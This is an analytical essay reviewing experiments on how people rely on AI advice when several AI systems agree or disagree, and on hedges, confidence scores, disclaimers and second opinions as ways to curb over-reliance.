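People with more expertise may be harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues analysed 1,440 decisions by teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players. For each question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI helpers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The study used 16 helpers in total, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were between 30% and 80% accurate.

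Teams switched 82% of the time when both helpers gave the same correct answer, compared with 68% on average and 45% when the helpers disagreed, even if one of them was right. The helpers clearly improved the teams' accuracy, which rose from 42.8% for first answers to 81.7% for final answers. A helper picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. However, the tournament was not a randomised test of agreement, and questions that both helpers got right may have been easier or come with better explanations.

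To judge discrimination, we also need to know what teams did when both helpers gave the same wrong answer. Gor and colleagues state that over-reliance then rose above 10%, as teams abandoned correct first answers. Their detailed breakdown doesn't support this. It shows no over-reliance in the 421 cases where a team started with the correct answer and the two helpers agreed with each other. The breakdown does contain an over-reliance rate of 12.9%, but that covers the 62 cases where neither helper gave the team's correct answer, whether or not the helpers agreed. Any case where the helpers agreed on a wrong answer against a correct team must be among those 62, so the evidence is thin either way.

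Teams changed their answers most often because the helpers agreed. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams mentioned as they decided. Players followed the helpers' agreement in about 55% of the revisions analysed, and a confidence score in about 2%. The paper reports that following agreement was 100% accurate, but the analysis left out questions that the team and both helpers all got wrong, where following agreement would most obviously fail.

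Agreement between a helper and the team had a stronger harmful effect. When a team's first answer was wrong and one helper repeated it while the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases, compared with 2.0% when no helper repeated the team's mistake. The first figure comes from only 31 cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting their own vote, these teams in effect saw a two-to-one majority for their answer.

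Agreement should be safer to follow in the quiz than in the prediction tasks. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two helpers that are both wrong will seldom give the same answer. The players could also check an answer against the clues. Someone guessing a stranger's income from seven facts has only two options and no similar way to check an answer.

### Pressure or corroboration

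There are two common explanations for why people follow a unanimous panel. They may feel pressure to go along with the group, which psychologists call normative conformity. Or they may reason that several systems would not all give the same answer unless it was right. Psychologists call this informational conformity, but it is an inference from corroboration, and often a sensible one.

In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, published in 1956, participants made simple visual judgements after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. They went along with it in 37% of trials on average. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that their participants responded both to social influence and to the statistical value of a majority. Participants' comments support both explanations. One wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and another wrote "felt I had to go along".

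The numerical evidence for pressure is weaker. Participants' average ratings of how much the AI had pressured them were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not differ significantly between panels and single AIs. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the recidivism task with five AIs (a correlation of 0.42). Nine tests would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time even if pressure had no effect.

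Pressure should also grow when the AIs seem more like people. In a second study, with 88 new participants, the researchers gave each of three AIs a face, a name and a conversational tone. Switch fractions were 63% for income, 41% for recidivism and 52% for dating, compared with 64%, 40% and 45% for the plain panels. None of these differences was significant, and neither were the differences in accuracy, RAIR or RSR. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but its results don't support the idea that people follow AI panels for the same reasons they follow a group of strangers.

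Changes in confidence fit corroboration better. After unanimous advice from three AIs, average confidence on the 0-to-6 scale rose from 3.90 to 4.41 in the income task, 3.66 to 4.06 in the recidivism task and 3.86 to 4.26 in the dating task. Someone who gives in to pressure without being convinced has no reason to feel surer. But these averages include people who had agreed with the panel from the start, so they don't isolate those who changed their minds.

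Research on opinions gives mixed results on whether more agents have more influence. According to NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups*, three AI agents that disagreed with a person changed that person's opinion more than one agent did, but the influence dropped with five. In *The More, the Stronger*, people who discussed two paintings with five agents shifted their opinions more than people who talked to one. Neither result can show whether people were following evidence, because the questions had no correct answers. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addresses part of this problem by distinguishing people who only go along with a group of AIs from people who change their beliefs.

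Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose another kind of pressure, which comes from the legitimacy that workplaces and other institutions give algorithms. An employee might follow her company's software because she feels she is supposed to. This pressure could matter in an office, but it applies to one algorithm as well as to three, so it does not explain why unanimity adds so much.

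Agreement among several AIs is much stronger evidence than one AI's answer if the AIs err independently. Suppose a participant is right 64% of the time, each AI is right 70% of the time, and all of them err independently. When she disagrees with one AI, it is right 57% of the time. When she disagrees with three unanimous AIs, they are right 88% of the time, so switching is much easier to justify if she can't judge their reasons. In the income task, however, the panel seems to have been right in only about half of the cases where a participant disagreed with its unanimous answer. Participants may have reasoned correctly from a false assumption that the AIs were independent.

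In six experiments with 1,197 participants in the UK, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025, *How wise is the crowd*) found that people judged human informants who agreed with each other to be more accurate and more competent, even when they knew nothing else about the informants' competence. The paper's simulations support this inference when the informants are independent and unbiased. Participants relied less on agreement when the informants were systematically biased, for example because they had an incentive to give the same answer.

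### What happens if users learn that the systems share errors

The two explanations make different predictions about a traveller who learns that her three systems tend to make the same mistakes. If she treats agreement as corroboration, her acceptance of unanimous answers should fall towards the rate in the single-answer condition as the overlap in mistakes grows. In the copying example, the more often B and C copy A, the less their agreement adds to A's answer. She should not discount splits in the same way, because a split in that example is as informative as before.

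If she is responding to pressure, the news should make little difference to what she accepts, because three systems still disagree with her. Her confidence might fall without her final answers changing.

A fall in acceptance would therefore be good evidence for corroboration. If acceptance didn't change, the result would be ambiguous, because the user might be treating agreement as evidence but failing to see why shared errors weaken it. Pfänder and colleagues cite earlier research in which people ignored many cases where one source depended on another. Neither Tsuchiya and Baba nor Gor and colleagues tested what happens when people learn how much the AIs' errors overlap.

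Experiments at the Wharton School suggest that people expect ensembles, which combine the predictions of several algorithms, to be more accurate than a single algorithm. In *Wisdom Of The Algorithmic Crowd*, Xue, Puntoni and Mellers (2024) asked 91 people to imagine forecasting rain on their wedding day. They rated the average of ten AI forecasts as more accurate than the forecast of one AI picked at random. Another 89 people considered predictions of heart disease and rated the average of ten AIs above both a single AI and a human expert. People also found an automated financial adviser more attractive when its website mentioned ten algorithms instead of one.

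These participants saw one combined prediction, or only a description of it, and never had to accept or reject an answer that was right or wrong. They trusted many algorithms more than a single one, and that extra trust could raise both H and F.

Another of the experiments, with 799 people, is more relevant to shared errors. Xue and colleagues first explained to participants that noise is random error and bias is error in a consistent direction. Each participant then judged predictions of whether a song would reach the Billboard Top 100, made by a single algorithm, by averaging algorithms trained on the same data, or by averaging algorithms trained on different data. Averaging reduces noise in both cases, but it reduces bias only when the data differ. Participants credited averaging with reducing bias but not noise.

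These participants thought a group of algorithms protected them against consistent error, which is a risky belief when all the systems agree. If three systems have learned the same mistake about power banks, their agreement does not protect the traveller from it. In a later abstract covering thirteen experiments, Xue and colleagues add that consumers do seem to recognise that the diversity and relevance of the training data affect how much bias a group removes. A note that all three systems rely on the same sources might therefore make some users more careful. Companies have less reason to add such a note than to advertise the number of models, since the same abstract reports that describing a product as a collection of algorithms makes people more willing to buy it.

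## What users do when the systems disagree

When the panel is split, the traveller can tell that at least one system is wrong about her battery, but not which one. She may start to doubt A's answer whether or not it is right, a response called general doubt. She may use the split to find the error, for instance by seeing that C converted the capacity to watt-hours and A did not. Or she may act as if she had seen only A's answer.

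Suppose that without a panel she accepts 95% of A's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, as the single-answer group did in the battery experiment. If the panel has three independent systems, each right 80% of the time, it splits on 36% of A's correct answers and 96% of its incorrect ones. In the table, general doubt lowers her acceptance of every split answer by 30 percentage points, while finding the error lowers it by the same amount, but only when A is wrong. Neither changes her acceptance of unanimous answers.

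| Response to a split | H | F | Δ among split answers | Δ over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| General doubt | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Finding the error | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

General doubt raises Δ here only because the panel splits more often when A is wrong. If the panel split on 40% of both correct and incorrect answers, general doubt would lower H and F by 12 points each and leave Δ at 0.15. Finding the error would still raise Δ, to 0.27. To tell the two responses apart, an experimenter has to know how often the panel split on correct and on incorrect answers, and how people treated each kind when it did.

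### Second opinions on every answer

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people could see a second opinion beside an AI's answer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave a verdict on each review without explanation and was right on 15 of them.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's verdict, while three other groups also saw another worker's verdict. The researchers had collected the workers' verdicts beforehand, without showing them the AI's. They then picked workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

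With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance (F) fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6, so H fell by 6 points and Δ rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly. Changes of this size lead to more right decisions only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time, and this AI was right 75% of the time.

Most of this looks like general doubt. When one of these peers disagreed with the AI, the odds that a participant followed the AI were about 70% lower than in the control group if the AI was right, and 68% lower if it was wrong. The peers disagreed with 18% of the AI's correct verdicts and 40% of its incorrect ones, so even indiscriminate doubt would lower F more than H. Unlike the unanimous panels in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a peer who agreed with the AI didn't make people follow it more often. If anything, they followed it a little less, perhaps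 because having a second adviser at all made them warier.

People also doubted the AI when very inaccurate peers disagreed with it. The published agreement rates imply that the peers who agreed with the AI least were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance. When one of them disagreed with the AI, the AI was still right 74% of the time, about as often as usual. The peers who agreed most were right about 72% of the reviews, and when one of them disagreed, the AI was right only 57% of the time. Participants should have given much more weight to disagreement from the more accurate peers, but disagreement from either group reduced reliance by roughly similar amounts.

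People who saw the poor advisers had both the largest fall in over-reliance and the largest rise in under-reliance, because those advisers disagreed so often. Lu and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by using adversarial second opinions to turn people away from a trustworthy system.

The participants had little chance of doing better. They did not know how accurate their peers were, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of 280 to 300 words. That is too fast to read a review in full, so many participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied on the two verdicts, which gave them no way to find the error themselves.

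The second experiment, with 516 new people, more closely resembles a panel of AI systems. The researchers reused the peers' verdicts but told some participants that the verdicts came from another AI model, trained with a different algorithm. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell significantly in all but the group that saw a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first.

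Of these groups, that one most resembles people using Microsoft's Council. Its members rejected more correct answers than the control group did, did not accept significantly fewer incorrect ones, and were significantly less accurate overall. This result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that a second AI is worse than a second person. Lu and colleagues found no significant effect of the stated source, so the gap between the groups could be chance. Their main tests also treat each person's 20 decisions as if 20 different people had made them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

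Also, the verdicts attributed to the second AI actually came from humans, and a real second AI might share more of the first one's mistakes.

### Second opinions on request

Much of the harm in these experiments came from peers who disagreed when the AI was right. If people have some sense of when the AI is wrong, they might avoid this harm by asking for a second opinion only when they feel they need one. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues had 336 people click a button if they wanted to see a second opinion.

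Across all participants, the button did not help, since under-reliance rose significantly and over-reliance did not fall significantly. But only about a third of the people with access to the button ever used it, including 31 people whose peers usually agreed with the AI.

The researchers compared these 31 people with members of the control group who were similar in age, education and other characteristics. Over-reliance (F) was 0.47 among those who asked and 0.61 among their matches. Accuracy was 73% and 69%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, we can infer that H was about 0.80 for those who asked and 0.79 for their matches. Δ was therefore about 0.33 and 0.18, and nearly all of the difference came from F, as one would expect if people were finding the errors.

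This result is probably too favorable, because people who ask for advice may be more careful than people who don't, and nobody knows which members of the control group would have asked. Those who asked did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of such reviews) than when it was right (47%).

A rough calculation also suggests that the second opinions cannot explain the whole 14-point difference in F, some of which probably existed before anyone pressed the button. The peers disagreed with about 40% of the AI's incorrect verdicts, so people who asked about half the time would have seen a dissent on about 20% of them. Even if they had rejected the AI's verdict every time they saw a dissent, F would have fallen by only about 12 points from 0.61.

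Among participants whose peers rarely agreed with the AI, those who asked had lower over-reliance than those they were matched with, but higher under-reliance. The promising pattern appeared in only one of the two groups.

### Dissent with reasons

People who see only a model's verdict have nothing to examine. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) also showed people why two models disagreed. Their 178 participants read 20 hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Everyone saw the verdicts of one model, which was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews. One group also saw the words in each review that supported the model's verdict. Another group saw those words, then a second model's opposite verdict and the words that supported it.

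People who saw the second model's case relied significantly less on the first model's wrong verdicts than people who saw only the first model's case. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers had picked only reviews on which the two models disagreed, 20 in all, so participants couldn't use the disagreement itself to tell which of the first model's verdicts were wrong. To get better at accepting its correct verdicts and rejecting its wrong ones, they had to learn something from the highlighted words or from reading the review more closely.

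Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely become more dismissive. But with about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop. With 12 correct verdicts and 8 incorrect ones, a fall of 15 points in both H and F would lower accuracy by just 3 points (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15). If H fell by two-thirds as much as F, accuracy wouldn't change at all. The results are therefore about as consistent with general doubt as with better judgement.

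The results do show that a second model's dissent has an effect beyond giving people more to read. Another group saw words for and against the first model's verdict, all taken from that model's own analysis. This group relied on the first model's wrong verdicts more than the people who saw a second model disagree. An opposing verdict from another model seems to influence people more than mixed evidence from a single model.

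The highlighted words may not have helped. Mishra and colleagues, discussing this work, report that adding each model's words to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance. Perhaps the words mainly persuaded users to accept the verdict they accompanied.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person answered and then read one, two or three passages from a fictional AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. The disagreement was between outputs of a single assistant rather than different systems.

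When all three passages agreed on the correct answer, 11 of the 12 people whose first answer was wrong switched to it, and when all three agreed on a wrong answer, 8 of the 9 people whose first answer was right switched to that. When the passages split two to one, 27 of 38 people switched to a correct majority and 11 of 16 switched to an incorrect one. So among people who disagreed with the majority, H fell from 92% to 71% and F from 89% to 69%, while Δ stayed close to zero. The groups are small, but this is almost exactly what general doubt would produce.

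Participants had little basis for choosing between the passages. Lee and colleagues had edited the correct and incorrect ones to make parallel cases, one about British universities and research institutes and the other about German ones, and had told participants not to search for the answer. Some participants picked the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, and others picked the one that fitted what they already believed. One was confident in Germany because two of the three passages named it, though one of those two was only a paraphrase of the other.

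Inconsistent passages made people rate the assistant as less capable. They may also have made people read more carefully. People who saw contradictions scored higher on a short comprehension test, though only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct. The benefit was clear for those who read two passages but not for those who read three. Two passages may be easier to compare than three, but an experiment with a single question isn't enough to establish that.

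### A contradiction inside one answer

A single AI answer can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-option questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, some of which included an explanation. The researchers found that 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves.

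One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compares these numbers can see that Brazil has only about half. This contradiction is much more useful than a split vote because it shows which part of the answer is wrong.

People accepted 69.7% of incorrect answers when the explanations were contradictory, 83.3% when they were consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So a contradiction seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without doing much more.

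Kim and colleagues could not measure how contradictions affect people's acceptance of correct answers, because none of the explanations for correct answers contained one. People might also distrust a correct answer if its supporting details contained a mistake. The contradictions were also accidental and appeared in only three questions, which may have been easier than the other nine.

### Disagreement between parts of one system

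In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the disagreeing verdicts came from one model, GPT-5.1, rather than from independent systems. The researchers asked it about each car's price three times, once with photographs, once with specifications and once with both. Half of the 240 participants saw the photograph and specification verdicts beside the one based on both, and the effect of seeing them differed greatly depending on whether those two agreed.

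| | H, hidden → shown | F, hidden → shown | Δ, hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and specifications agree | 70.8% → 80.0% | 62.5% → 75.0% | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| Photographs and specifications disagree | 68.8% → 69.4% | 53.8% → 53.3% | 0.15 → 0.16 |

People followed the overall verdict more often when they saw that the parts agreed, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Seeing that the parts disagreed did not change their behavior.

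The evidence that people ignored a useful warning is weak. Mishra and colleagues suggest that disagreement contained some information about errors, since people caught more of the AI's mistakes on the cars where the parts disagreed, even when they couldn't see the disagreement. But the comparison rests on eight incorrect verdicts with disagreement and eight without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

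The mistakes on those cars may have been easier to spot, but they were no more common. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time, whether or not the parts agreed. Disagreement was therefore no reason to doubt the verdict, and people who ignored it were no worse off. Their mistake was to trust the verdict more when the parts agreed, even though agreement didn't make it more likely to be right.

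A dissenting peer had a large effect, so it is still puzzling that a dissenting part had none. One possible reason is that the overall verdict always matched one of the two parts, so participants saw two verdicts against one. A split like that might not lower confidence, although two-to-one panels of separate AIs did make Tsuchiya and Baba's participants less willing to switch. Participants may also have assumed that the overall verdict already took the conflict into account, as readers of a synthesis of several AI answers easily could. Or they may not have looked at the separate verdicts, and the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

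### Comparing the designs

The table compares each display of disagreement with the version of the same experiment without it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, H and F cover only people who initially disagreed with the majority.

| Experiment | Who disagrees | Reasons shown? | Effect on H | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, first experiment, peers who usually agree | A person and an AI | No | Down 6 points | Down 12 points |
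| Lu and colleagues, second experiment, "AI" that usually agrees | An AI and a person labelled as an AI | No | Down | No significant change |
| Lu and colleagues, third experiment, 31 people who asked | A person and an AI | No | About 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Reingold and colleagues | Two AI models, on every review | Highlighted words | Not reported separately | Down |
| Lee and colleagues, three passages | Several outputs of one assistant | Yes, equally plausible on both sides | 92% → 71% | 89% → 69% |
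| Kim and colleagues | Statements within one explanation | Yes, and they expose the error | Not measurable | 83% → 70% |
| Mishra and colleagues, cars on which the parts disagree | Parts of one AI system | For half the participants | No change | No change |

F was clearly lower and H was steady only among the 31 people who asked for a second opinion, and this is the least reliable comparison in the table. When researchers measured both rates in larger or randomised groups, usually both fell or neither changed.

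None of these experiments tested several independent, modern AI systems that gave reasons for their answers, which is what the traveller would see in Model Council. Reingold and colleagues came closest, but their models were simple text classifiers trained on the same reviews. People in most of the experiments also had no good way to check which answer was right, whereas the traveller can look for the watt-hour figure on her battery.

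### Turning doubt into discrimination

Reasons seem most likely to help when users can check them. On the Nobel question, both sides offered fluent arguments that nobody could verify, and Δ stayed near zero. On the question about Brazil, the explanation contained the numbers needed to refute it, and F fell.

Kim and colleagues found better evidence for this when they added links to sources. Without explanations, sources raised H from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered F from 78.2% to 68.2%, so Δ rose from −0.11 to 0.05. Δ started below zero because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. With explanations, sources made less difference, raising H from 78.2% to 79.9% and lowering F from 82.8% to 76.9%.

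The sources were mostly accurate, so they sometimes gave people a dissenting opinion more reliable than the AI's. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. But people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its answer 63% of the time if they had opened a source and 76% of the time if they hadn't. Some of that difference may again be because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

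For a panel, this suggests showing the point that makes the answers differ, along with a way to settle it. Mishra and colleagues similarly propose explaining why the verdicts differ. In their experiment, each explanation supported its own verdict, and none addressed the conflict. For the traveller, a synthesis that mentions C's conversion could also show her where to find the voltage on the case. None of these experiments tested such a display.

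A record of how reliable each system is would have helped the participants in Lu and colleagues' first experiment, who could then have ignored the peers who were right only 42% of the time. But an overall score is of limited help in judging particular answers. Suppose that system A is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and system B about 70%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, A is right 79% of the time, so the traveller should side with A unless she knows something more. If she always sides with A, she accepts everything it proposes and her Δ is 0.

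Records for separate topics can help her more. Suppose half of her questions are about airline rules, which A gets right 95% of the time and B 60%. The other half are about arithmetic, where the figures are reversed. If she knows only whether the systems agree, she does best by accepting A's answer when they do and rejecting it when they don't. Her H is then 0.74 and her F is 0.09, for a Δ of 0.65. If she also has the records, she can accept all of A's answers about rules and reject its arithmetic answers only when B disagrees. F rises to 0.16, but H rises to 0.98, so Δ increases to 0.82.

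Such records would be hard to produce for a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask about anything. They would also have to be accurate. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became better at telling good advice from bad when they saw how likely the advice was to be correct, how accurate the AI tended to be on different cases, or how uncertain the AI was. But in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, expressing doubt based on the model's poor estimates of its own uncertainty helped much less than expressing doubt only about wrong moves.

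Telling people to be careful when systems disagree takes little effort, but it would probably just add to their general doubt. Lu and colleagues suggest combining second opinions with "cognitive forcing", a family of techniques that make people think about a question before they accept an AI's answer. They note that these techniques have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Someone who pauses but has no way to check the answer may reject more answers.

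Explaining the statistics may not be enough either. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people counted sources that relied on one another as if each were separate evidence, although their instructions were to give weight only to independent sources. It could be just as hard to teach users that one system's disagreement may mean very little.

Designers could also change when people see a disagreement. Lu and colleagues suggest showing a second opinion only when the AI's estimated chance of being correct is low, or replacing one random adviser with the majority view of several. With either change, users would see fewer correct answers paired with a misleading dissent. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts of a system only when they conflict, so that agreement can't make a wrong answer seem more credible. But their participants ignored the conflicts,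 so this wouldn't make the conflicts more useful.

An instruction is more likely to help if it says what the systems disagree about. A general warning such as "These answers differ, so be careful" gives the traveller a reason to leave either battery at home. If the warning is "These answers differ over the watt-hours, which are printed on the back", she can check them, then pack the 24,000 mAh battery and call the airline about the 30,000 mAh one.

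## What a display of disagreement should be compared with

Suppose researchers gave some travellers the warning about watt-hours and others only A's confident "yes", and found a higher Δ among those who got the warning. Learning about the disagreement might have helped them, but the two screens also differ in other ways. A panel usually gives people more to read, so they spend longer on the question. It also sounds less certain than a single answer. If it proposes the majority's answer instead of A's, that answer may also be right more often. Researchers need several comparisons to find out which of these differences matters.

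### Five conditions

The traveller asks about the 30,000 mAh battery, and A and B answer incorrectly. Here is what she might see in each of five conditions.

| Condition | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Single confident answer | "Yes, you can pack it." |
| Single hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but I think you can pack it." |
| Single answer with a confidence score | "Yes, you can pack it. Confidence: 70%." |
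| Majority answer, votes hidden | "Yes, you can pack it." (A program chose this answer because two of the three systems gave it.) |
| Panel, votes shown | "Yes, you can pack it. Two systems say yes and one says no." |

Each pair of conditions answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Confident answer and hedged answer | The effect of sounding less certain |
| Hedged answer and answer with a score | The effect of doubt that varies with how likely the answer is to be right |
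| Confident answer and majority answer with votes hidden | The effect of proposing better answers |
| Majority answer with votes hidden and with votes shown | The effect of knowing how the systems voted |
| Answer with a score and panel with votes shown | Whether other systems' votes are a better warning than A's own estimate, provided both screens propose A's answer |
| Confident answer and panel with votes shown | All the differences together |

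Researchers could put hedges on randomly chosen answers, as often as the panel splits. These hedges would make people more cautious but give them no information about which answers are wrong. If researchers instead put hedges only on questions that split the panel, a hedge gives the same information as a disagreement flag, so comparing those hedges with a vote count would show what the count adds.

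If the panel prints three full answers, the five conditions don't control for length. Researchers could control for it by adding a sixth condition that shows three answers, all from A. More text doesn't necessarily help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested people who were checking AI-generated answers. Those given relevant passages from the source document worked faster than those given the whole document, and did about as well. Those given a language model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate.

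A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Three independent systems, A, B and C, are each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. A user accepts 95% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, whether they come from A or from the majority. When she sees a two-to-one vote, both rates fall by 10 percentage points.

| Display | H | F | Δ | Right decisions |
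|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 80.0% |
| Majority's answer, votes hidden | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 87.2% |
| Majority's answer, votes shown | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 84.3% |

The rise in right decisions between the first and last displays came entirely from the better answers. Showing the votes lowered the share of right decisions by 2.9 points. A team that tested only those two displays would miss this drop and could truthfully report that the panel raised both Δ and the share of right decisions. Despite the drop, the votes would be worth showing if accepting a wrong answer were more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

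The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes closest to comparing hidden votes with visible ones. They deliberately made agreement uninformative because earlier studies had mixed up the effect of seeing a disagreement with the effect of getting worse advice. This is a good way to test whether visible agreement persuades people, but a designer should also run the comparison on questions where the systems agree as often as they normally would.

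### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured the effect of expressing doubt about AI answers regardless of whether they were correct. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In one group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

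People who saw first-person hedges answered correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who saw none. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis splits accuracy by whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, which gives H and F.

| What participants saw | H | F | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.22 |
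| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 0.36 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 0.41 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 0.28 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.31 |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% | 0.43 |

In both groups Δ was slightly higher for answers with a hedge, even though the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Most of this increase seems to come from extra caution, because d′ was almost the same with a hedge (1.29) as without one (1.26) in the first-person group, and lower with a hedge in the impersonal group (0.91 compared with 1.18). A panel that raises Δ by 0.05 over a confident answer may therefore have no more effect than an "I'm not sure" placed at random.

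The gains also depend on how often the AI is right. With these values of H and F, a first-person hedge leads to more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For an impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%.

Hedges also led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A panel could likewise help by prompting the traveller to check the battery's label, even if she learned nothing from the votes.

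People in the first-person group also accepted fewer wrong answers than the no-hedge group on answers that carried no hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but seeing some hedges may have made people warier of all the AI's answers. Seeing a few split panels could have the same effect. An experimenter who compared only split and unanimous answers within one group would miss it, which is a reason to include a group that never sees the votes.

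The last row of the table gives the share of people who didn't see the AI's answer but reached the same one. Nearly everyone in this group searched the internet, and they were right more often than people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Because this AI was wrong half the time, the result isn't a reason to avoid a much better assistant. But it does suggest that researchers should also compare a panel with a search engine when people can look up the answers.

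### Confidence scores

Like votes among several systems, a confidence score can vary from answer to answer, but it needs only one system. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested a simple version with 184 people, who each solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five options, saw advice from a simulated AI that was presented as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

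On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and the same people's accuracy rose by only 2 points. They responded to the labels in much the same way on both sets. They tended to follow high-confidence advice and ignore low-confidence advice, whether it was right or wrong.

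The 20-point gain is probably more than a real score could achieve, because Fregosi and colleagues call a label "calibrated" if it fits the individual answer, which requires knowing whether that answer is right. A system whose 80% scores are calibrated in the statistical sense is still wrong on one in five of those answers. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap between 20 and 2 points may come from differences between the puzzles. Every piece of advice carried a label, so the experiment cannot show whether labels are better than no labels.

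Other experiments did include people who saw no score, and their results are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from the same language-model responses, half of which were wrong. A score for the whole response made people less confident in their own answers but did not reliably improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also found no statistical evidence that adding estimated probabilities improved accuracy on their visual puzzles, though their groups were small.

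More detail did not solve the problem. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, participants who saw a diagram with a separate score for each step of the argument checked outside sources less often than people who saw no scores. Participants who saw colours marking the model's uncertainty about each word agreed with the AI more often. A detailed panel could similarly lead the traveller to study the three systems' arguments instead of turning the battery over to read the label.

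A designer can compare confidence scores with votes before running an experiment with users. In the example with independent systems, B agrees with 80% of A's correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones. A confidence label from A would be just as informative if A expressed high confidence in those same percentages of correct and incorrect answers. A designer whose system can do this gains no information by adding B. But Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods often leave language models overconfident when they are wrong. B's errors may also overlap with A's, so the designer would have to measure both the overconfidence and the overlap.

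### Disclaimers, highlights and unstated answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other ways of changing a single answer. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. One group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. Another saw advice with highlights on words the model had been unsure of. A third read an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

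For the logic questions, H and F below cover only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The values of Δ are calculated here from the published rates.

| Advice on the logic questions | H | F | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| With the answer left unstated | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

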